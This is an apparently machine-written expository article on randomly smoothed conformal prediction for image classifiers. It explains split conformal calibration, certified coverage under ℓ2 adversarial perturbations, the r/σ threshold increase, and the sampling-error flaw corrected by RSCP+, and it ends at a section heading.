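# Conformal prediction with randomly smoothed scores: how coverage is certified against adversarial inputs

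## Prediction sets, coverage and what an attacker changes

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for attaching a guarantee to a predictive model's output. With a classifier, it returns a set of labels instead of a single label, and the set contains the true label with a probability the user chooses in advance, often 90% or 95%. It treats the classifier as a black box and assumes almost nothing about the data beyond a symmetry condition called exchangeability. The guarantee holds even when the classifier is poor, but the sets are larger.

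An attacker can break the symmetry condition. Changes to an image that are too faint for a person to notice can make a classifier confidently wrong, and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, November 2026) still describes modern classifiers as sensitive to them. *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Gendler, Weng and colleagues, 2022) introduced randomly smoothed conformal prediction (RSCP), the first conformal method with a guarantee against such changes. RSCP averages a score over random noise, so that a small change to the input cannot shift the average far. It also loosens the test that each label has to pass by a matching amount.

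### How split conformal prediction builds a set

The version in general use is split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, trace to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues. A developer trains the classifier on one part of the labelled data and holds back another part, the calibration data. For an input x and a label y the trained classifier outputs a predicted probability π(x, y), which may or may not be accurate. The rest is a short recipe, given here as in Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*:

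1. Choose a non-conformity score S(x, y), a number that is larger the worse label y fits input x. One minus the predicted probability will do.
2. Compute the score of each of the n calibration inputs, paired with its true label.
3. Sort these n scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. That score is the calibrated threshold q.
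4. For a new input, compute the score of every possible label and keep each label whose score is at most q.

Suppose there are ten calibration images and the target is 80%, so α = 0.2. The sorted scores are 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.19, 0.27, 0.36, 0.45, 0.58 and 0.81. Since 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, which rounds up to 9, q is the ninth score, 0.58. For a new image, the classifier assigns 0.56 to cat, 0.43 to dog and 0.01 to horse, which gives scores of 0.44, 0.57 and 0.99. Only the first two are below q, so the prediction set is {cat, dog}. An easier image, with 0.97 on cat, gets the set {cat}.

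The n + 1 in the formula is the finite-sample adjustment. Without it, the threshold would be the eighth score, 0.45, and dog would drop out of the prediction set. With 1,000 calibration points and α = 0.1, the adjustment only moves the threshold from the 900th score to the 901st, so it makes little difference in practice. It matters more when calibration data are very scarce. With ten points and a 95% target, the formula requires an eleventh score, which doesn't exist, so the procedure sets q to infinity and returns the trivial set, which contains every label.

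### Why the set covers the true label

A sequence of random items is exchangeable when every reordering of it has the same joint distribution. This is weaker than assuming independent draws from a single distribution. Such draws are exchangeable, but so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, where each card changes the odds for the next.

Training ended before calibration began, so the score is a fixed function. If the n calibration pairs and the test pair are exchangeable, then so are their scores S₁, …, Sₙ and Sₙ₊₁, where the last belongs to the test input with its true label. Leave ties aside for a moment. By symmetry the test score is equally likely to be the smallest of the n + 1 scores, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest, with probability 1/(n + 1) for each rank. The prediction set C(Xₙ₊₁) contains the true label Yₙ₊₁ exactly when Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q. Since q is the k-th smallest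 calibration score, that happens exactly when the test score is among the k smallest of all n + 1. Therefore

P[ Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(Xₙ₊₁) ] = k / (n + 1) = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

In the example the coverage is 9/11, about 82%. The unadjusted threshold would have given 8/11, about 73%, which misses the target. If scores are tied, the first equality becomes "at least", so the coverage guarantee still holds. Without ties, coverage is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

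This argument holds however good or bad the classifier is, but it requires calibration data that was not used in training. A classifier usually fits its training examples better than new ones, so scores computed on training examples would make the threshold too low.

The coverage probability is an average over draws of the calibration data and over test inputs. For one calibration set, coverage may be a little above or below the target. With 1,000 calibration points and a 90% target, it is typically between 88% and 92%, according to Angelopoulos and Bates. Coverage can also differ greatly between groups even when the average meets the target. In their example, 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B, so sets that always cover the truth for group A and never for group B have 90% coverage.

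### Two scores and two sign conventions

Nearly all the experiments on robust conformal classification use one of two scores. The simpler one is the score of the worked example,

HPS: S(x, y) = 1 − π(x, y).

Gendler and colleagues call this score HPS, for homogeneous prediction sets, and later papers credit it to Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016), in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, among others. It gives the smallest sets on average, but it tends to cover hard inputs too rarely and easy ones too often. For example, if the classifier gives each of an image's ten possible labels a probability of about 0.1, every label has a score near 0.9, and with q = 0.58 the set is empty.

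The adaptive score, APS, comes from Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*. It adds up the probability of all the labels that the classifier ranks above y, and then adds a random fraction of y's own:

APS: S(x, y) = [sum of π(x, y′) over all labels y′ with π(x, y′) > π(x, y)] + u · π(x, y),

where u is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. For the cat-and-dog image with u = 0.5, the score of cat is 0.28, that of dog is 0.56 + 0.215 = 0.775, and that of horse is 0.995. On the image with ten nearly equal labels, an APS threshold of 0.9 keeps nine of them, which is a fair report of how little the classifier knows about it. The random fraction breaks ties and lets coverage come out at exactly the target level. It also means that APS can give two different scores to the same input and label on two occasions, a detail that matters once there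 is an attacker.

Both scores lie between 0 and 1. Both also point the same way, with large values for a bad fit, and this is the convention in the work on RSCP, on its corrected form RSCP+ and on the score transformation PTT. The later methods, from the CDF-aware sets (CAS) of Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, onwards, use conformity scores, where large values mean a good fit. HPS then becomes the predicted probability itself, under the name TPS (threshold prediction sets), and APS gets a minus sign. Everything downstream flips with the sign:

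| | Non-conformity score | Conformity score |
|---|---|---|
| Simple score | HPS: 1 − π(x, y) | TPS: π(x, y) |
| Position of q among the sorted calibration scores | ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest | ⌊(n + 1)α⌋-th smallest |
| Keep label y when | its score is at most q | its score is at least q |
| An attacker tries to | raise the true label's score | lower the true label's score |
| Making the sets more cautious means | raising q | lowering q |

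The half-brackets in the right-hand column mean rounding down. In the example, ⌊11 × 0.2⌋ = 2, the second-smallest true-label probability is 1 − 0.58 = 0.42, and the labels with probability at least 0.42 are again cat and dog. The papers on robust sets use slightly different formulas for the quantile's position; the table gives the positions required for the rank argument to hold.

Coverage holds for any score, even pure noise, so coverage alone cannot distinguish a good method from a useless one, but set size can. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (Yan, Romano and Weng, 2024) calls one method more efficient than another when its sets are smaller, and the rest of the literature uses the term the same way. The comparison only makes sense between methods with the same guarantee. The trivial set, which contains every label, has perfect coverage under any attack,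 so a robust method is useful only to the extent that its sets are smaller than the full list of labels.

### The attack

The attacker in this setting leaves the calibration data alone and alters the test input. The name for this is evasion, as opposed to poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the calibration data. The clean input is x, the classifier receives a perturbed input x̃, and the only restriction is a limit on the distance between them:

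‖x̃ − x‖₂ ≤ r.

The ℓ2 norm on the left is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, and r is the radius. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) explain in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that, with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a radius of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. The true label stays the same, so a slightly altered picture of a cat is still labelled as a cat.

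The attacker wants to remove the true label from the prediction set, whereas the usual aim is to change the classifier's top answer. If an attack on the cat image makes the classifier rank dog first and cat second, the classifier is wrong, but a prediction set with both labels still contains the true one.

The guarantees assume an attacker who knows nearly everything. In their 2026 paper, Zargarbashi and colleagues let the attacker know the model's architecture, its parameters and the clean input. The attacker lacks only the random noise, which the defender draws afresh for each query after the attacker has chosen the perturbation.

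Robust coverage is the ordinary guarantee with this attacker added. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, state it as

P[ Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(x̃) for every x̃ with ‖x̃ − Xₙ₊₁‖₂ ≤ r ] ≥ 1 − α.

The defender must build the prediction set from x̃ without seeing the clean input, and the set must contain the true label for every x̃ in the ball of radius r around that input. Setting r = 0 gives ordinary coverage. The probability is still an average over inputs, so robust coverage does not guarantee that any particular image is safe. It also lacks the upper bound that exchangeability gives ordinary coverage, and a robust method will usually cover clean inputs more often than the target requires.

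Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, point out that this definition is vague for random scores such as APS, because x̃ alone no longer determines whether the set at x̃ contains the label. They let the attacker fix a perturbation first, then take the probability over the data and the method's own random draws. This agrees with the original definition when the score is deterministic, since an attacker with full knowledge will pick a bad point in the ball whenever one exists. The order matters when the score is random, because an attacker who knew the draws in advance could look for a perturbation that defeats those particular draws.

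The rank argument fails here because it requires the test score to be interchangeable with the calibration scores, and the attacker has changed only the test score. Suppose that in the example a clean test image has a true-label score of 0.30, below q = 0.58, and a perturbation raises it to 0.90. The test score now ranks eleventh out of eleven. If an attacker can do this to every test image, coverage falls to zero, because the threshold is computed from clean data and does not change. Real attacks are less effective than that, but Gendler and colleagues saw coverage drop from 90% to about 30% on the image benchmark CIFAR10. Calibrating on attacked images would make the scores interchangeable again only if the defender could apply the attacker's own rule to the calibration data, and an attacker can treat each input differently.

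### Averaging over noise

If a defender knew how much a score could rise within the ball, they could allow for that when setting the threshold. Nobody can compute this maximum rise directly for a modern neural network, and it may be close to 1, the largest possible value. Randomized smoothing avoids the problem by replacing the score function with a smoother one whose rise can be bounded.

The technique comes from classification. Cohen and colleagues turn any classifier into a smoothed classifier. At an input x, the smoothed classifier returns the label that the original returns most often when Gaussian noise is added to every pixel of x. The standard deviation of the noise, σ, is called the smoothing level. They proved that the smoothed classifier's label cannot change within a certain ℓ2 distance of x, and that this distance grows with the share of noisy copies that receive that label.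 The proof assumes nothing about the original classifier, so the technique works with networks far too large for methods that analyse a network layer by layer.

The reason is that the noisy copies of x and x̃ form two clouds of the same shape, with centres at most r apart. If r is small compared with σ, the clouds mostly overlap, and only the parts that don't overlap can make the averages of a bounded function over them differ. The noise is much larger than the attack. On a 32 by 32 colour image, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical ℓ2 length of about 28, compared with perhaps 0.5 for the perturbation, and Cohen and colleagues suggest that the large random changes "drown out" the small deliberate one.

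A one-dimensional example shows the effect. Suppose a function equals 0 for negative x and 1 for positive x. Moving from x = −0.05 to x = 0.05 changes its value from 0 to 1. If we average the function over Gaussian noise in x with σ = 0.5, the same move changes the average only from 0.46 to 0.54.

The averaged step is Φ(x/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Φ(t) is the probability that a draw from this distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, falls below t. Thus Φ(0) = 0.5, Φ(1) is about 0.84 and Φ(2) is about 0.98. The inverse, Φ⁻¹, turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1. It stretches the scale near 0 and 1. Going from 0.50 to 0.60 is an increase of 0.25 standard deviations, while going from 0.89 to 0.99 is an increase of 1.10. The inverse appears often in this subject because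 it turns the averaged step into the straight line x/σ, whose slope of 1/σ is the steepest that any smoothed function with values between 0 and 1 can have on this scale.

Smoothing reduces accuracy and requires more computation. The classifier has to work on noisy inputs, and more noise makes it less accurate. In Cohen and colleagues' 2019 experiments on ImageNet, a large image collection, raising σ from 0.25 to 1.00 cut the smoothed classifier's accuracy on clean images from 67% to 44%. Nobody can compute the average over all possible noise exactly, so a program estimates it by running the network on many noisy copies of the input and averaging the results. This is called a Monte Carlo estimate, and for a classification certificate it can take about 2,000 passes through the model per input.

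Gendler and colleagues applied the idea to scores instead of votes. For each label, they average the non-conformity score over noisy copies of the input, and they do the same for every calibration point. Because they average calibration and test inputs in the same way, clean inputs remain exchangeable and the rank argument still holds for them.

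## Smoothing the score and raising the threshold

Averaging the score over random noise limits how far an attacker can raise it. Gendler and colleagues add that limit to the calibrated threshold, and most of the mathematics is about finding the limit.

### The score

Given a base score S(x, y), such as HPS or APS, write its smoothed score as

s(x, y) = E[ S(x + v, y) ],

where E is the average over the Gaussian noise v. RSCP uses this average on the Φ⁻¹ scale:

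S̃(x, y) = Φ⁻¹( s(x, y) ).

The base score has to stay between 0 and 1 because Φ⁻¹ accepts nothing else. S̃ itself can be any real number.

Φ⁻¹ is an increasing function, so it leaves the calibration scores in the same order, and on clean data ordinary conformal prediction returns the same set from S̃ as from s. The change of scale is useful because it makes the limit on an attacker's effect the same at every value of S̃.

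### Why the score rises by at most r/σ

The bound is

| S̃(x̃, y) − S̃(x, y) | ≤ ‖x̃ − x‖₂ / σ.

Mathematicians call such a function Lipschitz with constant 1/σ, meaning that its value changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. Gendler and colleagues took the result from *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019), which proves it for any function with values between 0 and 1, even a discontinuous one.

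Fix a label y and take a tiny step from x in a direction u of length 1. Write the noise as σZ, where Z is standard normal in every coordinate. The average then changes at the rate

(1/σ) · E[ S(x + σZ, y) · (Z·u) ].

Here Z·u is the component of the noise in the direction of the step. It is positive for noisy copies ahead of x and negative for those behind. The formula contains no derivative of S because a step shifts the noise distribution and doesn't change S. The shifted distribution puts more weight on points ahead and less on points behind, so the average score rises fastest when the high scores lie ahead.

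Suppose we know only the current average, p = s(x, y), and want to find the base score that makes the rate as large as possible. The score must lie between 0 and 1 and average p, and a unit of score placed at Z contributes Z·u to the rate. The rate is therefore largest when the score is 1 where Z·u is largest and 0 everywhere else. The points where the score is 1 form a half-space, meaning all the points on one side of a plane perpendicular to the step. For the average to be p, the plane must sit at Z·u = −Φ⁻¹(p). Any other score with the same average is below 1 somewhere ahead of the plane and above 0 somewhere behind it, so moving score from behind to ahead would increase the rate.

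For the half-space, the expectation works out to φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), where φ(t) = exp(−t²/2)/√(2π) is the height of the bell curve at t. No base score can therefore make the average rise faster than φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)). By the chain rule, S̃ changes at a rate of at most

[ 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) ] · [ φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ ] = 1/σ.

The average p cancels, so the same limit applies at every point on the straight line from x to x̃. That line is at most r long, so the total change is at most r/σ.

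Cohen and colleagues had reached the same half-space without derivatives, by comparing the two noise distributions directly. Among all functions that average p at x, a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to the perturbation has the most extreme average at x̃. The lowest possible value there is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖x̃ − x‖₂/σ), and by symmetry the highest has a plus sign in place of the minus. Half-spaces reach both values, so the average alone cannot give a tighter bound. A tighter bound requires more information about the score, which CAS uses.

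Salman and colleagues also prove a simpler lemma that bounds the slope of the average itself, without Φ⁻¹, by √(2/π)/σ, or about 0.80/σ. The half-space argument tightens this to about 0.40/σ, the maximum of φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, which occurs at p = 0.5. Even this bound is loose near the ends of the scale, since φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) is only 0.28 at p = 0.80 and 0.10 at p = 0.95. An average already close to 1 cannot rise much further, and using the Φ⁻¹ scale accounts for this.

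### Raising the threshold

RSCP changes split conformal prediction in two ways. First, for both calibration and test inputs, it averages the base score over N noisy copies of the input and applies Φ⁻¹ to the average. Second, it raises the threshold from q̃, the value calibrated on these new scores, to q̃ + r/σ, and keeps each label whose new score is at most that.

The guarantee follows in a few lines, for the exact smoothed score; the proof leaves out the error from using N samples. Suppose the true label Y of a clean test image X passes the ordinary test, so that S̃(X, Y) ≤ q̃. Then for any x̃ within r of X,

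S̃(x̃, Y) ≤ S̃(X, Y) + r/σ ≤ q̃ + r/σ,

and Y is in the prediction set at x̃ as well. Therefore

P[ Y ∈ C(x̃) for every x̃ with ‖x̃ − X‖₂ ≤ r ] ≥ P[ S̃(X, Y) ≤ q̃ ] ≥ 1 − α.

The last inequality follows from the rank argument for clean data. The proof makes probability statements only about the clean image, so the attacker's algorithm doesn't matter. Gendler and colleagues state the theorem for one perturbed input, but the same argument gives coverage for every input in the ball simultaneously, because a single event at the clean image guarantees that all of their prediction sets contain the true label.

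If a developer can show by any means, with or without Gaussian noise, that an attack raises a score by at most M, then comparing the score with q + M gives robust coverage. Much of the later work keeps this argument and looks for a smaller M.

If r = 0.125 and σ = 0.25, then r/σ = 0.5, and a calibrated threshold of 0.80 on the 0-to-1 scale rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.80) + 0.5) = Φ(0.842 + 0.5) = Φ(1.342), or about 0.91. With HPS, this lowers the average probability a label needs under noise from 0.20 to 0.09. If the noisy copies of a picture average 0.58 for cat, 0.24 for dog, 0.12 for fox and 0.06 for horse, the ordinary set is {cat, dog} and the robust set is {cat, dog, fox}. The constant slope of 0.40/σ would have raised the threshold to almost exactly 1, so the set would also have included horse and practically any other label.

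The label probabilities add up to 1, so at most five labels can reach 0.20, but up to eleven can reach 0.09. On a data set with ten labels, RSCP can therefore return the trivial set of all ten labels for an image if the classifier gives them all about the same probability under noise.

### Keeping the ordinary threshold

Some users may prefer small sets and accept weaker protection, provided they know how weak it is. For them, Gendler and colleagues propose using the smoothed score with the ordinary threshold q̃. Coverage on clean data is then the usual 1 − α, and the drop under attack is bounded. If the clean score of the true label is at most q̃ − r/σ, no perturbation within the radius can raise it above q̃. The share of calibration scores below q̃ − r/σ therefore shows how much coverage remains under the worst attack.

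Lowering the example's threshold of 0.80 gives Φ(0.842 − 0.5), or about 0.63. If 850 of 1,000 calibration points have a smoothed score of 0.63 or less, the bound is 850/1,001, or about 85%. This bound is τ in the paper's notation, and coverage under attack is at least τ by the second theorem.

Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* that the theorem is wrong as stated. Coverage, averaged over calibration sets and test points, is a fixed number, but τ depends on which calibration points the developer drew, so it can exceed the true coverage by chance. The proof relies on a lemma about quantiles at a level fixed in advance, whereas here the level depends on the data. Massena and colleagues describe the mistake as a form of overfitting and also found it in a proposition of the 2024 paper on CAS. The mistake doesn't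 affect RSCP's main guarantee, because there the user fixes 1 − α before seeing any data.

The error should be small in practice. With 5,000 calibration points and a τ near 85%, chance would typically move the figure by about half a percentage point. But a certificate must hold even on lucky draws, and fixing this requires only some extra data. Massena and colleagues set aside m further labelled points, independent of the calibration set, and count how many would keep their true label under the worst attack. This count follows a binomial distribution, for which exact confidence bounds exist. If 4,250 of 5,000 points pass, coverage under attack at that radius is at least about 83.8%, with 99% confidence. They also show how to get bounds at every radius simultaneously by dividing the permitted failure probability among roughly 2m separate bounds. In the example, this would lower the figure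 to a little over 82%. Another advantage of their version is that it describes the calibration set the developer will actually use, rather than an average over all the sets that might have been drawn.

### Coverage under attack

Gendler and colleagues tested the method with a target coverage of 90% on CIFAR10, CIFAR100 (images of the same size in 100 classes) and ImageNet (1,000 classes). They used ResNets, a standard type of image network, with 110 layers for the two CIFAR sets and 50 for ImageNet. They split the images not used for training into equal halves for calibration and testing, which gave 5,000 calibration points on each CIFAR set and 25,000 on ImageNet, and averaged the results over 50 random splits.

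They attacked the ordinary method with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes small steps in the direction that increases the classifier's loss and returns to the ball whenever it leaves it. They attacked the smoothed scores with SmoothAdv, a variant that Salman and colleagues designed for smoothed classifiers. SmoothAdv averages the classifier's predictions over noisy copies of the input, then looks for the perturbation that most reduces the averaged probability of the true label. An earlier attack averaged the loss instead, which amounts to looking for an input that fools the original classifier despite the noise, and it worked poorly. Salman and colleagues found that their attack grew stronger as it used more noisy copies, up to about 128.

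The coverage figures below are for HPS.

| | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius r | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Smoothing level σ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Noisy copies per input, N | 256 | 256 | 64 |
| Ordinary conformal prediction, under PGD | 27.27% | 29.24% | 38.02% |
| Smoothed score with ordinary threshold, under SmoothAdv | 86.78% | 87.10% | 88.12% |
| RSCP, under SmoothAdv | just above 90% | just above 90% | just above 90% |

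Most of the recovery happens without raising the threshold. It can't all be credited to averaging the score, because the second and third methods also used a classifier trained on noisy images, which was much harder to fool. On CIFAR10, the attack cut the ordinary classifier's accuracy from 89.94% to 26.7%, but cut the noise-trained classifier's accuracy only from 75.19% to 65.18%. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of averaging from the effect of changing the classifier.

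For HPS, SmoothAdv is close to the ideal attack. The smoothed HPS score is one minus the averaged probability of the true label, so the attack directly targets the quantity that determines coverage. The attack is less directly tied to the APS score, which may partly explain why Gendler and colleagues measured higher coverage for smoothed APS than for smoothed HPS. For both scores, the average of the worst-coverage bound τ was slightly below the measured coverage. Either a better attack exists or the bound is somewhat pessimistic, but these results don't show which.

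Raising the threshold makes the prediction sets larger. Yan and colleagues later found that on CIFAR10 with HPS, the average set grew from 1.482 labels with the ordinary threshold to 2.108 with the higher one. The sets are larger even when no one attacks. On clean images, RSCP covered the true label more often than the 90% target, and its sets were about as large as under attack. Gendler and colleagues suggest running a detector for adversarial inputs and using RSCP only on the inputs it flags. That would make the sets smaller on average, but the guarantee would then depend on the detector, which an attacker with full knowledge could also try to fool.

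As usual, of the two base scores, APS gave larger sets than HPS. On CIFAR10, APS coverage was nearly the same for all ten classes, while HPS covered bird, cat, deer and dog too rarely. The overall pattern also held for other network types, DenseNet and VGG, although VGG gave larger sets, especially on CIFAR100.

Adversarial training did not remove the need for the higher threshold in an experiment by Gendler and colleagues on CIFAR10. They trained the classifier on SmoothAdv attacks with the same r and σ as in the test, which is the most favourable case because a real defender would not know the attack so precisely. With the ordinary threshold, the sets became smaller for both scores, but coverage still did not fully reach the target. It rose slightly with HPS and fell slightly with APS.

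They also compared RSCP with a 2020 method by Cauchois and colleagues for more general shifts between calibration and test data. That method also raises the threshold, but it estimates the amount from clean data and so cannot account for a later attack. Under attack, it missed the 90% target with the classifier trained on clean images and with those trained on weak noise (σ of 0.0625 and 0.125). It reached the target with the classifier trained at σ = 0.25, though without a guarantee, and its HPS sets were larger than those of RSCP.

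### How much noise to use

Robust coverage holds for any σ, so the choice of σ affects only the size of the sets. More noise reduces r/σ, and therefore the increase in the threshold, but it also lowers accuracy. The table shows both effects on CIFAR100 at r = 0.125. The third column gives the average probability that an HPS threshold requires after the increase, if it required 20% before. The accuracy figures come from Gendler and colleagues, who trained and tested each classifier with noise at the stated level.

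| σ | r/σ | Probability a label needs, down from 20% | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0625 | 2 | 0.2% | 64.6% | 41.2% |
| 0.125 | 1 | 3% | 58.1% | 42.0% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 9% | 50.7% | 40.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 14% | 39.0% | 33.7% |
| 1 | 0.125 | 17% | 25.6% | 23.6% |

The 20% is only a shared starting point for comparison. The actual threshold before the increase also changes with σ, because a less accurate classifier gives the true label a worse score.

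At the top of the table, almost any label enters the prediction set. At the bottom, the higher threshold hardly matters, but the classifier's first choice is wrong three times out of four. Sets on CIFAR100 were smallest in between, at r/σ = 0.5, and a σ of twice the radius worked well on all three data sets with both scores. This rule of thumb comes from experiments at small radii and has no theory behind it. Gendler and colleagues also mention choosing σ by cross-validation, which means trying several values on held-out data. Those data have to be separate from the calibration set, since otherwise the score would depend on the calibration points and the rank argument would no longer apply.

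Under this rule, certifying a larger radius with the same increase in the threshold requires more noise, which makes the classifier less accurate. For r = 0.5, σ has to be 1, and at that noise level the CIFAR10 classifier was right on only 48% of clean images, compared with 75% at σ = 0.25.

The guarantee holds for any classifier, but the noise also limits which ones give informative sets. When Gendler and colleagues applied RSCP on CIFAR10 to a network trained only on clean images, with σ = 0.5 and r = 0.125, the average set contained 9 of the 10 labels. Such a network wasn't trained on heavy noise, so it does little better than guessing. The true label then scores no better than the others, the threshold ends up near the top of the scale, and nearly every label passes. To avoid this, in their main experiments they trained the classifier on images with noise added at the same σ that the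 score uses. They also mention placing a denoising network in front of an existing classifier. A developer who wants informative sets from an existing model will therefore usually have to retrain it or add a denoiser, and change it again for a different σ.

RSCP takes much less than N times as long as the ordinary method when the N noisy copies go through the network in one batch. The same batch serves all the labels, because each pass through the network gives the probabilities of every label. With 256 copies in one batch on a single graphics card, RSCP took 0.031 seconds to produce a CIFAR10 prediction set, compared with 0.019 seconds for the ordinary method. Sending the copies one at a time took almost five seconds. On ImageNet, with 64 copies in one batch, RSCP took 0.44 seconds and the ordinary method took 0.10 seconds.

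Gendler and colleagues increased N until coverage and set size stopped changing. They saw almost no difference beyond 256 copies, and often beyond 64. For ImageNet they used 64 because the graphics card didn't have enough memory for more.

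## The error from random sampling and the first valid correction

RSCP's proof assumes the exact average of the score over all possible noise. A program can only average over N noisy copies of the input, and Yan and colleagues pointed out that the proof does not hold for this estimate. Their corrected method, RSCP+, was the first with a proof of robust coverage for scores that a program can compute. However, with unmodified HPS and APS scores, RSCP+ returned the trivial set, which contains every label, for every image in their experiments.

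### Where the proof breaks

Write the Monte Carlo estimate as

ŝ(x, y) = (1/N) · [ S(x + v₁, y) + … + S(x + v_N, y) ],

where v₁, …, v_N are fresh draws of the Gaussian noise. RSCP's algorithm uses Φ⁻¹(ŝ) wherever its proof has Φ⁻¹(s). The gap between the two depends on how much the score varies from one noisy copy to the next. A score between 0 and 1 whose average is 0.80 has a standard deviation of at most 0.40, so with 256 copies the standard error of the estimate is at most 0.40/16 = 0.025.

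On clean data, coverage holds despite this error for any number of copies N, even N = 1, provided that calibration and test inputs get the same number. Each estimate is a function of one labelled image and of noise that the program draws in the same way for every image. The calibration estimates and the clean test estimate are therefore still exchangeable, which is all the rank argument requires. Yan and colleagues write out the proof and cite APS as a precedent, since its random fraction u already makes its score random. The sampling error spreads the scores out, but the threshold is a quantile of those same noisy scores and so already accounts for the spread.

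To cover attacked inputs, RSCP requires the score to rise by at most r/σ when the input moves by r, but a score estimated from random samples can exceed this limit even when the input doesn't move. Two runs on the same image, with an exact average of 0.80, might give estimates of 0.78 and 0.82. On the Φ⁻¹ scale these are 0.77 and 0.92, which differ by about 0.14, although the bound allows no difference for an unchanged input.

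The proof of robust coverage had two inequalities:

S̃(x̃, Y) ≤ S̃(X, Y) + r/σ ≤ q̃ + r/σ.

The first holds for exact averages, but the second comes from calibration, which a program carries out on estimates. The 2022 proof does not connect the two.

Work on randomized smoothing usually estimates the average by sampling and then bounds the error with a concentration inequality, which limits how far an average of independent draws is likely to be from its expected value. RSCP estimates the average but doesn't bound the error. Gendler and colleagues named a high-probability bound on the approximation error as an interesting direction for future work. Two of them, Romano and Weng, later wrote the correction with Yan.

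### What "invalid" means here

Gendler and colleagues claim a finite-sample coverage guarantee in their abstract. The finite sample refers to the calibration points, which can be few, but the proof also requires an unlimited number of noisy copies. Zargarbashi and colleagues therefore call the uncorrected sets "asymptotically valid" in their 2024 paper on CAS, meaning that the guarantee holds only in the limit as the number of copies, N, grows.

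Nobody has reported an experiment in which RSCP's coverage fell below its target. Yan and colleagues tested uncorrected RSCP against SmoothAdv on CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and ImageNet with both scores, and measured coverage between 93.4% and 95.7% for a target of 90%. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) likewise describes RSCP's results as empirically sound but its formal guarantee as invalid.

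The likely reason is that real scores rise less than the r/σ increase, which allows for the worst case, a half-space score. The difference leaves room for sampling errors of a few hundredths.

But that slack isn't guaranteed, and uncorrected RSCP can fail badly in a constructed example. The example has two labels and a classifier that gives probability 1 to one label on one side of a flat boundary and to the other label on the other side. Every clean image lies on its correct side, 0.844 from the boundary. The settings are those of the CIFAR10 experiments, with r = 0.125, σ = 0.25 and N = 256.

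Noise carries about one copy in 2,700 across the boundary, so the exact HPS average of the true label is 0.00037. For 91% of the images, none of the 256 copies crosses and the estimate is exactly 0. With many calibration points, the 90% quantile is then also 0. Φ⁻¹(0) is minus infinity, so adding r/σ = 0.5 leaves the threshold unchanged, and a label enters the prediction set only if its estimate is 0. If an attacker moves every image 0.125 straight towards the boundary, about one copy in 500 crosses. The chance that none of the 256 copies crosses falls to 60%, and so does coverage, which is below the 90% that RSCP is meant to guarantee.

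With 10,000 copies per image, the same attack would leave coverage at about 98%, which is consistent with a guarantee that returns as N grows. Although no real classifier looks like this one, the theorem is supposed to hold for any classifier, and users can't check how close theirs comes to a bad case. Gendler and colleagues found that extra copies had little effect, but they tested only three data sets and one kind of attack, so their results don't rule out a bad case elsewhere.

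### Would it be so hard to bound every calibration score?

Yan and colleagues reject one natural repair, which is to keep the proof about exact averages and bound the error of each estimate. The threshold depends on the whole calibration set, so the developer would need bounds on all the calibration scores. If each of 10,000 calibration points has a bound that holds with probability 0.999, the chance that all the bounds hold is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.000045. They conclude that a developer would need far fewer calibration points or a much higher confidence level for each bound, and that either could seriously hurt performance.

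The multiplication is right, but the conclusion is too pessimistic about the higher confidence level. The standard tool here is Hoeffding's inequality. For N independent draws between 0 and 1, the probability that their average exceeds its expected value by t or more is at most exp(−2Nt²), and the same holds for falling short by t. Setting this probability equal to β and solving for t gives the margin

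b = √( ln(1/β) / (2N) ).

The margin depends on the failure probability β only through the square root of a logarithm, so a much smaller β widens it only a little. With N = 256, a single bound that may fail 1% of the time has a margin of 0.095. Splitting the same 1% evenly over 10,000 points gives each a failure probability of one in a million and increases the margin by a factor of √3, to 0.164. Reducing it to 0.095 again would take three times as many noisy copies.

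The bounds also don't all need to hold. If each holds with probability 0.999, about ten of the 10,000 will fail, and the chance that more than 25 fail is below one in 10,000. A developer could allow for 25 failures by taking the threshold 25 places higher in the sorted list of upper bounds, which amounts to calibrating at 90.25% instead of 90%.

So this approach was possible, and CAS later used a version of it. Yan and colleagues instead avoided bounding the calibration scores.

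### RSCP+ step by step

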